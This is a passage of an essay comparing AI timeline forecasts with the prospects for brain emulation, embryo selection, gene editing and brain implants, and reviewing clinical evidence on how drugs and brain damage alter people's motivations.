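Their most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. They then extrapolate in several ways, for example by extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment or in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. Most results fall between early 2027 and mid-2028.

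Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecasts are also volatile. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. By April 2026 its forecasts were getting shorter again, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November.

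METR also measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of mostly software tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month in about nine months and a working year, or 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028.

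Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to fully automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. Data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support this. In October, AI agents completed 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The October rate implies a time horizon of perhaps three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. At METR's doubling rate, a tenfold difference is about a year of progress. Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing more slowly than the benchmark ones, which would mean a longer delay, but this is harder to judge from a few months of data.

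In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047. That is much later than the 2030s, the decade that prediction markets and models based on computing power point to.

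### The gap between the two

| Source | Milestone | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wissner-Gross, reported by TBPN Digest | Human minds moved to the cloud | 2031–2036 | A founder's prediction; Eon has a low standard for an "upload" |
| Schons | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, possibly 20–50 years later | Very large funding; some help from AI |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A human emulation that behaves just like the original | Median 2125; 10% by 2075, 90% by 2200 | No stated budget or level of AI help |
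| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| 2023 survey discussed by Sarma and colleagues | AI that outperforms humans at every task | Median 2047 | Respondents answered before the recent acceleration |

Leaving Eon aside, the early dates from each field put emulation about 20 years after advanced AI. The late dates, 2125 and 2047, put it 78 years after, and the neuroscientists' date is 98 years after the AI Futures Project's. The gap disappears only if Schons is right about emulation and the AI researchers of 2023 were right about AI. That combination is hard to believe now, because AI has improved so much since those researchers answered.

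The 20-year figure seems the most useful, but it is probably too low for the safety proposal. Copying a particular researcher would presumably come later than Schons's date, and the emulated researchers would then need time to solve the alignment problem.

These gaps are best understood as rough estimates of how long advanced AI would have to be delayed for emulation to be ready, if people did the research at something like today's pace. That is why they matter to the case for a pause. They do not predict how long after advanced AI the first emulation will appear. If AI surpassed every human expert in 2028, it would surpass neuroscientists too, and a forecast of 2125 that assumed ordinary research would no longer mean much.

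### How far to trust expert surveys

The survey is fairly good evidence that many neuroscientists take emulation seriously as a possibility, and that they have not settled which features of the brain store a memory. It is much weaker evidence of when emulation could happen. The earliest median date respondents gave for emulating any animal, even at 10 percent confidence, was 2035, so their forecasts have no track record yet.

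Surveys of AI researchers suggest that such dates can shift easily. The median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, the median was 2047 for that milestone and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labor. Some of that gap could reflect the time it takes to put a technology to use, but Sarma and colleagues report that wording alone can move answers by 10 to 15 years. They add that too few AI forecasts have been resolved to show whose methods work.

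In the neuroscience survey, too, people who rated themselves as more expert in memory, brain preservation or neural modeling did not give significantly different odds of decoding memories from a preserved brain. Respondents tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them, even though opinion was split. Some described their answers as "wild speculation". Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues caution that their results do not establish a scientific consensus on how brains store memories.

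They collected the answers in autumn 2024, before AI agents could do even a few hours of skilled software work. A new survey could ask neuroscientists for two sets of dates, one assuming AI stays about as capable as it is now and one assuming it takes over most of the research. The difference would show how much of the wait until 2125 comes from the difficulty of the problem and how much from the expected speed of human science.

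## Genetic enhancement and brain-computer interfaces

Genetic enhancement and brain implants start with a living brain, so neither requires the ability to copy one. Companies already sell one genetic method, but its effect is small, and the methods that might produce the minds MIRI's leaders want don't exist yet.

### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs in a laboratory and pick an embryo to implant. Embryo selection adds a genetic test before they pick. A technician takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from thousands of genetic variants at once:

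score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (zero, one or two) and w is the variant's estimated effect. Researchers estimate the effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of adults.

Genomic Prediction announced the first baby born from an embryo selected using genetic scores in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. At first, companies openly sold scores only for diseases. In 2025, Nucleus and then Herasight began advertising IQ predictions too. *How to Make Superbabies* (GeneSmith, 2025) reports that Herasight, then called Heliospect, had been quietly offering parents genetically optimized children since about 2023.

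### What the best of ten embryos is worth

The average gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score is

gain = m(n) × s

where n is the number of embryos and s is the standard deviation, among siblings, of the trait as the score predicts it. The other factor, m(n), is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance that all n do is Φ(x)ⁿ. The average of the largest draw follows from that, and for ten embryos it is 1.54.

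Finding s requires a score tested on siblings. The developers of a recent commercial score for cognitive ability tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database. For each standard deviation of difference in score, siblings differed by 0.355 standard deviations on a 13-question reasoning test. Results from such a short test are noisy. After correcting for the noise, the developers estimated a difference of 0.456 standard deviations in underlying ability.

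Siblings also differ less than strangers do. They share the same parents, so the genetic variance among them is about half that of the population, and the standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2. With 15 IQ points to a standard deviation, s is 15 × 0.456 ÷ √2, or 4.8 points. The best of ten embryos therefore gains 1.54 × 4.8, or about 7.4 points. Larger numbers of embryos add surprisingly little:

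| Embryos | m(n) | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.7 |

These results are close to the 6 to 9 points that Herasight advertises. Testing a score only on unrelated people would make the gain look larger. Across families, the commercial score's corrected correlation with ability was 0.521, which would imply a gain of 12 points (1.54 × 15 × 0.521). Most of this overestimate comes from ignoring how alike siblings are. The rest arises because, across families, a score also reflects advantages that accompany certain genes but aren't caused by them, such as having well-educated parents.

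### How far to trust that figure

The developers keep the formula for their score secret, so other scientists can't rebuild it and check the main result. One of the three reviewers of their paper recommended rejection for that reason.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev calculated a lower figure in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, where even the best possible score based on common variants would gain only about 6 points from ten embryos. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Gusev's ceiling is not corrected for noise in the test results, and without that correction the commercial score gains 5.8 points. The corrected figure seems better here because ability is what matters, but it depends on an estimate of how noisy the test is.

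Gusev also points to results that nobody can explain well. In one analysis of UK Biobank, the variants that seemed to raise a child's IQ directly tended to go with lower IQ when the parents carried them without passing them on (a correlation of −0.59). Gusev suspects hidden errors in the data more than a real biological effect, but such errors could distort the scores too. Astral Codex Ten, which discloses a conflict of interest involving Herasight, cites as reassurance that Alex Young, a geneticist known for finding this kind of error, endorses the company's research. Young knows the research well but works with Herasight, so the endorsement isn't independent.

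Ten usable embryos is also optimistic. *Superbabies* notes that a typical IVF cycle produces about five. The best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern modeled these losses for two groups of real patients using 2016 scores. A theoretical gain of about 3 points from ten embryos shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7. If today's patients lost the same proportion, a gain of 7.4 points would shrink to one or two, although young and fertile couples should do much better.

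Professional bodies mostly oppose polygenic embryo screening. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not offer it yet, even for diseases (ASRM, 2025). ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) rules out its use for nonmedical traits. ESHRE, the society's European counterpart, correctly objects that predictions for individuals are highly unreliable. In a study of families with about ten children each, the child with the highest score for height grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of them, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. Selection could still produce a real average gain over many children, however. A stronger objection is that buyers can't easily tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one. Live Science (2026) reports that there are no agreed standards of accuracy and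 that misleading advertising has few consequences.

A small average gain can still matter at the extremes. About 90,000 American babies are born through IVF each year, and normally about three of them would have an IQ above 160. If the average rose by 7.4 points and the spread stayed the same, about 20 would. The extra talent would be welcome, but this is very far from TsviBT's target of many people seven standard deviations, or 105 points, above average.

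### Repeating the selection

Larger gains require more rounds of selection. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would turn cells from several donors into stem cells, turn those into eggs and sperm, and combine them into embryos. They would then make new stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos and repeat the process. No child would have to grow up between rounds, so Gwern thinks a dozen generations might take about a year.

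Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) favors a variant that would select cells as they go through meiosis, the division that shuffles a parent's chromosomes before they enter an egg or sperm. If scientists could make cells do this repeatedly in a dish, Benson-Tilsen estimates that raising the score by more than ten standard deviations would take a few months and cost about $100,000. Because the score explains only part of intelligence, each standard deviation would add about a third of a standard deviation in IQ, for a total gain of about 50 points.

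That is enormous, but less than half of TsviBT's own target. At the same ratio, raising IQ by seven standard deviations would require raising the score by 21. With the newer commercial score, about 15 would be enough. If the parents were well above average, the process would also start from a higher baseline.

TsviBT regards correcting the epigenetic marks on DNA as an unsolved problem and the main bottleneck. In eggs and sperm, these chemical marks control which genes are active early in development, and cells that have spent months in a dish may have the wrong ones. In 2016 Japanese researchers bred healthy mice from eggs they had grown from skin cells, but that was only one successful round in mice. The full technique would require many reliable rounds in humans, and Gwern warns that it may be decades away.

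Even if the cells were healthy, nobody knows whether the score would still predict IQ. Researchers estimate each variant's effect in ordinary people, who carry a mix of helpful and unhelpful variants, and then add the effects together. No living person has a score ten standard deviations above average. One reader of GeneSmith asked what would happen if two variants that each raised IQ slightly combined to produce someone who could multiply twelve-digit numbers but not tie their shoes. Additive scores work well within the normal range and will probably work somewhat beyond it, but a gain of 50 points goes much further.

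Another reason to doubt genetic enhancement is what TsviBT calls Algernon's law. If a simple change made people cleverer without drawbacks, evolution should already have made it. TsviBT replies that natural selection can remove slightly harmful mutations only at a limited rate, and that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that burns more calories was a serious burden when food was scarce but is a minor one now.

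### Editing embryos

In a 2025 essay, GeneSmith, a software developer who runs a gene-editing start-up, proposes a roadmap for making many heritable edits directly to an embryo's DNA, affecting traits from diabetes risk to intelligence. Editing doesn't require many embryos, and it could introduce helpful variants that neither parent carries.

But editing embryos requires more genetic knowledge than selecting them. Neighboring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, so a variant that has no effect can still be a good marker for a nearby one that does. Choosing an embryo with the marker usually brings the useful variant along, but editing only the marker into an embryo has no effect. Gwern therefore lists unknown causal variants among the main limits on editing. *Superbabies* also expresses doubt that editing according to polygenic scores would be wise, even if tools for making hundreds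 of changes existed.

Making many edits also makes safety harder to ensure. According to a guess in a 2023 comment in *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence*, a few hundred correct edits would make someone smarter than any human who has ever lived. If each edit had a 1 percent chance of causing serious damage somewhere in the genome, only about one embryo in 20 would escape such damage after 300 edits. Developers could test edited cells and discard the damaged ones, but only if they could recognize the damage.

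Scientists have made much more modest changes in people. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after editing a single gene to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and many countries prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos. Since 2015, the US Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing applications for such pregnancies. No one has shown that editing can raise human intelligence.

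### Editing adults

Editing genes in adult brains would suit the safety proposal better than any other genetic method, because researchers who already understand alignment could become smarter. It is also much harder than editing an embryo, which begins as one cell, because the treatment would have to reach billions of cells. Doctors can treat sickle-cell disease by removing blood stem cells, editing them and putting them back, but they can't do that with neurons. The viruses that carry genes into the brain miss most of its cells.

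The treatment may also be less effective in adults because some genes that affect intelligence act in childhood, while the brain is wiring itself, and changing them at 30 may do nothing. TsviBT gives an "optimistic ceiling" of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That gain would still turn a good researcher into an extraordinary one, but the estimate is a guess that no trial has tested. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), TsviBT is sceptical that the effect could be large and asks for evidence about its size. The fund behind that round planned to give $2–4 million to human enhancement of all kinds in 2026, which is very little for problems this hard.

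Other ideas for enhancing adults include signalling molecules that might restore a childlike ability to learn, and transplants of more than 100 million neurons that might add to the brain's computing power. Human brain tissue grown in a dish can integrate into a rodent's brain to some extent, but TsviBT expects that large changes to an adult brain would risk damaging existing memories and causing mental illness.

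### The time it takes to grow up

A reader of TsviBT's *New cause area* estimates that enhanced children would need 20 to 25 years to become active researchers. A child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would therefore reach that stage in the late 2040s or early 2050s. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI researchers will arrive in 2027, at least 20 years earlier.

| Route | Possible gain | Main obstacles | First research by enhanced people |
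|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten embryos | About 7 IQ points | Too few embryos | Late 2040s |
| Repeated selection | 50 points or more | Epigenetic marks; untested genomes | About 2060, if the method is ready by the late 2030s |
| Hundreds of edits to an embryo | Similar in principle | Unknown causal variants; damage; law | About 2060, on the same assumption |
| Editing adult brains | At most 30–45 points | Delivery; closed developmental windows | Soon after a treatment works, but none is in sight |
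| Implants that connect brain tissue | Unknown | Too few connections; harm to neurons | Soon after a device works, but none is in sight |

TsviBT replies that nobody should be confident AI will arrive so soon. If superintelligence is 40 or 50 years away, getting enhanced people ten years earlier would reduce the risk noticeably. The argument is valid, but it applies only if AI development is slow or someone slows it. Another commenter, responding to TsviBT's overview of enhancement methods, had spent several years researching the subject but left to work on alignment because they believed there was not enough time for even one generation. TsviBT would like something faster but sees no alternative that is likely to work.

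### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain implants don't require waiting for a child to grow up, and they already help people. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed below the shoulders, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded. The implant's 1,024 electrodes record from the part of the brain that controls movement. Within a few months Arbaugh could control a computer cursor at 8 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, compared with about 10 for Neuralink's engineers using an ordinary mouse.

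Other implants restore speech. In 2023 a Stanford team described a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, who could produce 62 words a minute by attempting to speak. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. The software got about one word in four wrong when it used a large vocabulary.

These results are remarkable for people who have lost an ability, but they bring the user back towards what a healthy hand or voice can do. Typing faster wouldn't help a mathematician who is stuck on a proof because, as Carlsmith points out, controlling external devices isn't what limits the quality of thought.

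An implant would probably have to add something to the brain's own processing to improve thinking. TsviBT's preferred idea is to connect distant brain regions. About half the volume of a human brain is white matter, the long insulated fibers that carry signals between regions, compared with about a tenth in rodents. These fibers use a great deal of space and energy, so long-distance communication must have been useful enough for evolution to favor it, and more of it might make people smarter.

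TsviBT estimates that a brain-computer interface would need more than a million connections to have a major effect, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. The 2023 comment on human intelligence sets a higher bar, the bundle of fibers that joins the brain's two halves, and estimates that Neuralink falls short of it by a factor of about 100,000. Manufacturing more electrodes wouldn't be enough, because current ones kill more neurons than they record from. Electrodes also don't reproduce the two-way chemical signals at a synapse, which may be important for learning.

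Connecting two people's brains might need roughly a hundred times fewer connections, and TsviBT thinks it will probably be feasible soon. It is unknown whether two linked people would think better than two people talking. A fast link might save colleagues a lot of explaining without helping either of them come up with better ideas.

### Would enhanced people keep human motivations?

A child selected from ten embryos is an ordinary human being with a combination of genes that the parents could have produced anyway, and so should be about as trustworthy as a sibling. The remaining worry is that selecting for intelligence might change something else, because one genetic variant can affect several traits (pleiotropy).

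The evidence so far is mostly reassuring. Among more than 5,000 American children aged 9 and 10, those with higher scores on the commercial predictor had slightly fewer psychotic-like symptoms, fewer signs of ADHD and fewer behavior problems. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* compared siblings with different genetic risks of psychiatric disorders. After correction for multiple testing, its only significant result was that siblings with a higher genetic likelihood of autism had slightly higher cognitive ability at 16. Higher IQ is also genetically correlated with anorexia. Astral Codex Ten replies that parents whose child gets into Harvard don't grieve over a slightly higher risk of anorexia, and that selection only picks from the same natural range.

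That reply works for a gain of 7 points, but not for one of 105. The strongest association in the study of American children was a fall of 0.13 standard deviations in psychotic-like symptoms for each standard deviation of the score. Selecting the best of ten embryos raises the score by about one standard deviation, so the side effect is tiny. Reaching TsviBT's target would mean raising the score by about 15 standard deviations, and symptoms would fall by almost two standard deviations if the relationship stayed linear. That change sounds welcome, but a trait that nobody had measured, such as willingness to accept criticism, could move by three quarters of a standard deviation even if its association with the score was only 0.05.

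Scientists could select against side effects they knew about, and TsviBT suggests choosing genomes that favor health and sanity as well as intelligence. But the scores provide little information about honesty or compassion, because large genetic databases rarely include good measures of either.

Biological enhancement would probably preserve ordinary human motivations better than emulation, since an enhanced child has a human brain from the start and grows up among other people. TsviBT thinks values would be especially hard to reproduce in an emulation, because the deeper brain structures that shape them are more biologically varied than the cortex and so would take more scientific work to model. *A path to human autonomy* argues that a living brain limits how far someone can change, since most of its neurons last for life, while an emulation could copy and modify itself rapidly. It also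 warns that gene editing and implants could remove some of those limits. Implants in adults might also alter motivation directly, as some drugs and injuries do.

Emulation has one advantage over genetic enhancement, which is that it copies an adult whom others already know and trust, whereas nobody can know a child's character before the child exists. Even an enhanced child who grows up kind and brilliant might have no interest in AI.

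### Ethical objections

The most obvious objection is cost. IVF costs about $15,000 in the United States, so wealthy families would benefit first. Astral Codex Ten replies that new technologies usually get cheaper, as genome sequencing did, falling from about $100 million per genome in 2000 to around $100 now. Governments could also pay, as Israel already does for IVF. But the price of IVF has barely fallen in 25 years, and even with public funding, women would still have to go through weeks of hormones and minor surgery.

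The benefits would also be unequal between ethnic groups. Most genetic data come from people of European descent, and the commercial score's effect was only about two thirds as large in African American children. Better data should narrow the gap, but some biobanks that could supply them have been reluctant to share.

Some critics object that selection doesn't improve anyone, because it replaces one possible child with another. This is correct, and it weakens some complaints a selected child might make. Someone whose parents chose them for eye color without checking the cancer risk could reasonably think their parents foolish, but would not exist if the parents had chosen differently. A mistake in editing, however, would harm a particular person who could otherwise have been healthy.

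TsviBT concedes that a child can't consent to genetic enhancement. Enhancing children so that they can work on AI safety makes this problem worse, because a child raised to save the world would carry an unusual burden. Under TsviBT's plan, parents would make the genetic choices, the technology would be widely available, and the children would be free to become whatever they liked. Planners would therefore not know how many of them would choose to work on alignment.

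## Evidence from people whose brains have changed

The sceptical 2026 memo on brain emulation uses evidence from living people whose brains have changed through drugs, disease or injury to predict what an imperfect copy would be like. The memo points out that antidepressants alter emotional processing, that some sedatives impair memory formation, and that changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The memo infers that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules might well be coherent, but would probably differ from the original much as people change under long-term drug exposure, remaining recognizably the same person but with altered learning, emotional control and character.

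Clinical studies allow a rough test of this analogy.

### Drugs that change what people want

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward. Drugs called dopamine agonists activate dopamine receptors and relieve stiffness and slowness, but some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these problems impulse-control disorders.

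*Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010) reported the largest early study, known as DOMINION. Interviewers assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada without knowing which drugs each was taking, and found that 13.6 percent had at least one impulse control disorder. The rate was 17.1 percent among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 percent among those not taking one. A manufacturer supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, though that would presumably have biased it towards finding less harm. A bigger limitation is that the study assessed each patient only once, so it could not show whether the drug or the compulsion came first.

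A later cohort study dealt with that problem. *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders* (Corvol, 2019) describes 411 patients whom specialists interviewed every year for up to five years. Among those who began without a disorder, an estimated 51.5 percent of agonist users developed one within five years, compared with 12.4 percent of non-users. Higher doses and longer treatment each raised the risk. These figures are much higher than DOMINION's mainly because they count everyone who ever developed a disorder, including people who later recovered. The figure for non-users could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 30 percent, because only 55 of the 411 patients had never taken an agonist.

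Two studies of Parkinson's patients who had not yet started treatment found no more impulse-control symptoms than in healthy people, which is evidence against the disease itself being partly responsible. The drugs also seem to have the effect in people without Parkinson's who take them for tumors of the pituitary, a hormone gland below the brain. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies with 1,247 participants and found that the odds of a disorder were 2.4 times higher with an agonist. Most of the studies had a serious risk of bias, because patients on the drug often differed from the comparison group in age or illness.

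Only a randomized trial can rule out such differences. McAllister-Williams and Goudie report one in *A randomised double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of pramipexole in addition to mood stabilisers*, which studied people whose bipolar depression had not responded to other treatments. Pramipexole is one of the two agonists most often linked to compulsive behavior in Parkinson's. In the trial, both impulsive and manic symptoms increased. The trial closed early with only 39 patients (*Pharmacotherapeutic Options in Drug-Resistant Bipolar Depression*), and people with bipolar disorder may be unusually sensitive to the drug. But together with the link to dose in Parkinson's patients, the trial's results make a causal effect hard to doubt.

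Experiments on learning suggest how the drugs do this. Untreated Parkinson's patients learn normally from punishments but poorly from rewards. On an agonist, the pattern reverses, and they learn more from rewards and less from punishments. The drugs probably have this effect in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain central to reward. In early Parkinson's, this region keeps more of its dopamine supply than the neighboring dorsal striatum, so a dose high enough to restore movement may be too much for the reward system.

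This is close to the scenario in the memo. The patients remain articulate and remember their lives, but a chemical signal that guides their learning is wrong, and over months or years they come to want different things. An emulated researcher with the same fault might never gamble, but a researcher who learned too much from successes and too little from failures would be a poor judge of whether an AI system was safe to run.

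Still, about five in six of the agonist users in DOMINION had no impulse-control disorder at any one time. People with a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol problems are at higher risk. In one group of newly diagnosed patients, genetic differences accounted for an estimated 57 percent of the variation in who developed a disorder. The same error in an emulation's chemistry might therefore seriously harm one person's emulation and barely affect another's, which is a reason to choose carefully whom to scan.

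### Who notices the change

According to *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease*, few patients mention these problems unless asked, and doctors had prescribed the newer agonists for several years before anyone published the link. Some patients are embarrassed, and others have limited awareness of the behavior or don't connect it with their medicine.

Questionnaires are not much better. Baig, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD*, gave a screening questionnaire to 921 people with early Parkinson's and 295 people without it. It flagged 21 percent of each group, but long interviews found a difference between them. Among 88 patients who had screened positive, nine had a full disorder and 29 had a milder form, whereas only two people in the comparison group had a disorder, both of them compulsive eaters. Similarly,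 when Bilbao and colleagues pooled results from a standard impulsiveness questionnaire in the pituitary studies, patients on agonists did not score significantly higher, even though they had more disorders.

People might check an emulation by giving the original a personality test before the scan and the copy the same test afterwards. These results suggest that the copy could pass despite a serious change in motivation. Long interviews with the copy and with people who knew the original would probably work better, but they would have to continue for a long time, since in one cohort, the median delay between starting an agonist and developing a disorder was 23 months.

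Baig and colleagues also asked whether the new behavior was in character. In at least 13 of the 29 milder cases, patients described an exaggeration of an old habit, such as binge eating under stress. Of the nine patients with a full disorder, only two had had similar symptoms before, and the others called their behavior new or out of character. Nine people are too few to establish a pattern. If emulations did follow this pattern, small errors would exaggerate the person's existing weaknesses, which friends might recognize and forgive, and larger errors would add motives the person had never had.

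Stopping the drug usually helps, and Corvol reports that the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists. But Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues, in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed 78 patients with impulse-control disorders for an average of 4.4 years and found that 53.8 percent still had symptoms at the end. The two findings are compatible because many patients never stop taking the drug. Stopping can worsen their movement or cause anxiety, panic and depression, much like withdrawal from an addictive substance. An emulation's operators could fix such a problem more easily, by correcting the faulty rule and restarting the person from an earlier saved state, provided somebody had noticed the fault and knew which rule was wrong.

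### Damage that spares memory but changes motives

The memo treats wiring as the robust part of a person and chemistry as the fragile part. Some kinds of brain damage contradict this.

Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia destroys neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes. Loss of empathy is a characteristic early sign, often appearing while memory is still fairly good, whereas Alzheimer's disease usually affects memory first. In *Criminal minds in dementia*, Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025) combined 14 studies and found that, on average, 52.8 percent of patients with the behavioral variant had done something that could count as a crime, compared with 12.3 percent of those with Alzheimer's. The definition was broad and included violence, theft, traffic offences and urinating in public. The studies also measured such behavior in very different ways, and only 339 of their 236,360 participants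 had the behavioral variant.

A Swedish study, *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, found a similar contrast in 220 patients whose diagnoses were more certain because pathologists had examined their brains after death. It reports criminal behavior in 42.0 percent of those with frontotemporal dementia and 14.9 percent of those with Alzheimer's. Crime is a crude measure of motivation, since some of these patients probably no longer understood the rules or couldn't restrain themselves. Still, the comparison shows that people can lose much of their memory and stay fairly law-abiding, or keep their memory and change in ways that appall their family. So even if a copy remembered the original's childhood in detail, that would be little evidence that it had the same motivations.

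Injury to one part of the frontal lobes, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, can have a similar effect without a spreading disease. This region lies low behind the forehead, near the midline. According to *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, adults who injure it typically score normally on tests of language, memory and general intelligence, but become egocentric, make poor decisions and lack empathy. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway foreman who survived an explosion that drove an iron rod through his head. A more recent patient, EVR, was a happily married father and community leader before surgeons removed a large tumor. Afterwards, his personality changed profoundly and he lost his respect for social conventions.

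Controlled experiments find a real but much less dramatic effect. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) compared 25 people with damage to this region, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 with healthy brains. On each trial, participants could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handgrip at 30 to 70 percent of their maximum strength and earn two to ten. The credits were converted into money, which went to a stranger on half the trials.

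The ventromedial patients earned about as much for themselves as everyone else did, but about a quarter less for the stranger than either of the other groups. The damage seems to have reduced how much another person's gain was worth to them, since they had not become generally lazy or unable to understand the task. Damage near the midline was associated with less willingness to help, and damage slightly further to the side with more, compared with patients injured elsewhere. Researchers who measured how much of a brain they had copied correctly would therefore learn little from that about how kind the copy would be, or even whether it would be kinder or crueller than the original.

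Another recent experiment found no loss of motivation. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, showed participants photographs of child refugees and let them choose before each one whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The 13 patients with ventromedial damage chose feelings 47 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people with other brain damage and 37 percent for healthy people. The researchers had expected the ventromedial patients to choose feelings less often. With so few patients, they could have detected only a large difference. Choosing what to write about a photograph also takes much less effort than squeezing a handgrip for a stranger's benefit, so the patients may be willing to think about others' feelings but less willing to work for them.

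### Injuries in childhood

Age at injury seems to matter a great deal. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, studied people whose ventromedial cortex was damaged while they were growing up. As adults, they were unusually willing to accept breaking moral rules for their own benefit. People with the same kind of damage from adulthood often behave badly in daily life, but they rejected such rule-breaking as firmly as healthy people did.

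A likely explanation is that the region helps children acquire moral knowledge, which adults then store elsewhere. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two people, injured in early childhood, who lacked empathy and behaved amorally in their early twenties. It also cites research in which earlier damage led to milder problems with thinking but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning. These patients are very rare, so the evidence comes from a few cases and small groups.

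This finding is mildly encouraging for emulation, because a scanned adult's brain would already contain a lifetime of moral learning, and faulty update rules would not erase it immediately. The finding is less reassuring for genetic enhancement, which acts on the brain throughout childhood, although choosing among ordinary gene variants is very different from injuring a frontal lobe.

### Stimulation, antidepressants and hormones

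In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send regular pulses into a small region of the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's. Impulse-control disorders usually improve afterwards, probably because patients can reduce their medication. In a minority of patients, the stimulation itself may cause or worsen these disorders. Patients also choose more impulsively between closely matched options when the stimulator is on, whatever drugs they are taking.

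Researchers disagree about whether stimulation changes personality. In one striking case, a Dutch man treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder became devoted to Johnny Cash's songs and lost interest whenever the stimulator was off. Critics reply that ethicists have built a large debate on a few such cases. Stimulation also coincides with surgery, lower drug doses, the advance of the disease and the relief of being able to move again, any of which could make a person seem different to their family. The on-off comparisons are more convincing because only the current changes, but they measure single decisions rather than character.

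Trials in healthy volunteers avoid the confounding effects of illness. In a placebo-controlled experiment published in 2015, Molly Crockett and colleagues asked 175 adults to trade off money against electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. A single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant, made people willing to give up almost twice as much money to prevent shocks to either person. Levodopa, the main Parkinson's drug, removed people's usual tendency to take more care to avoid a stranger's pain than their own. Both drugs directly affected a moral choice with real consequences, but these effects followed a single dose, and nobody knows whether they would grow or fade over months of treatment.

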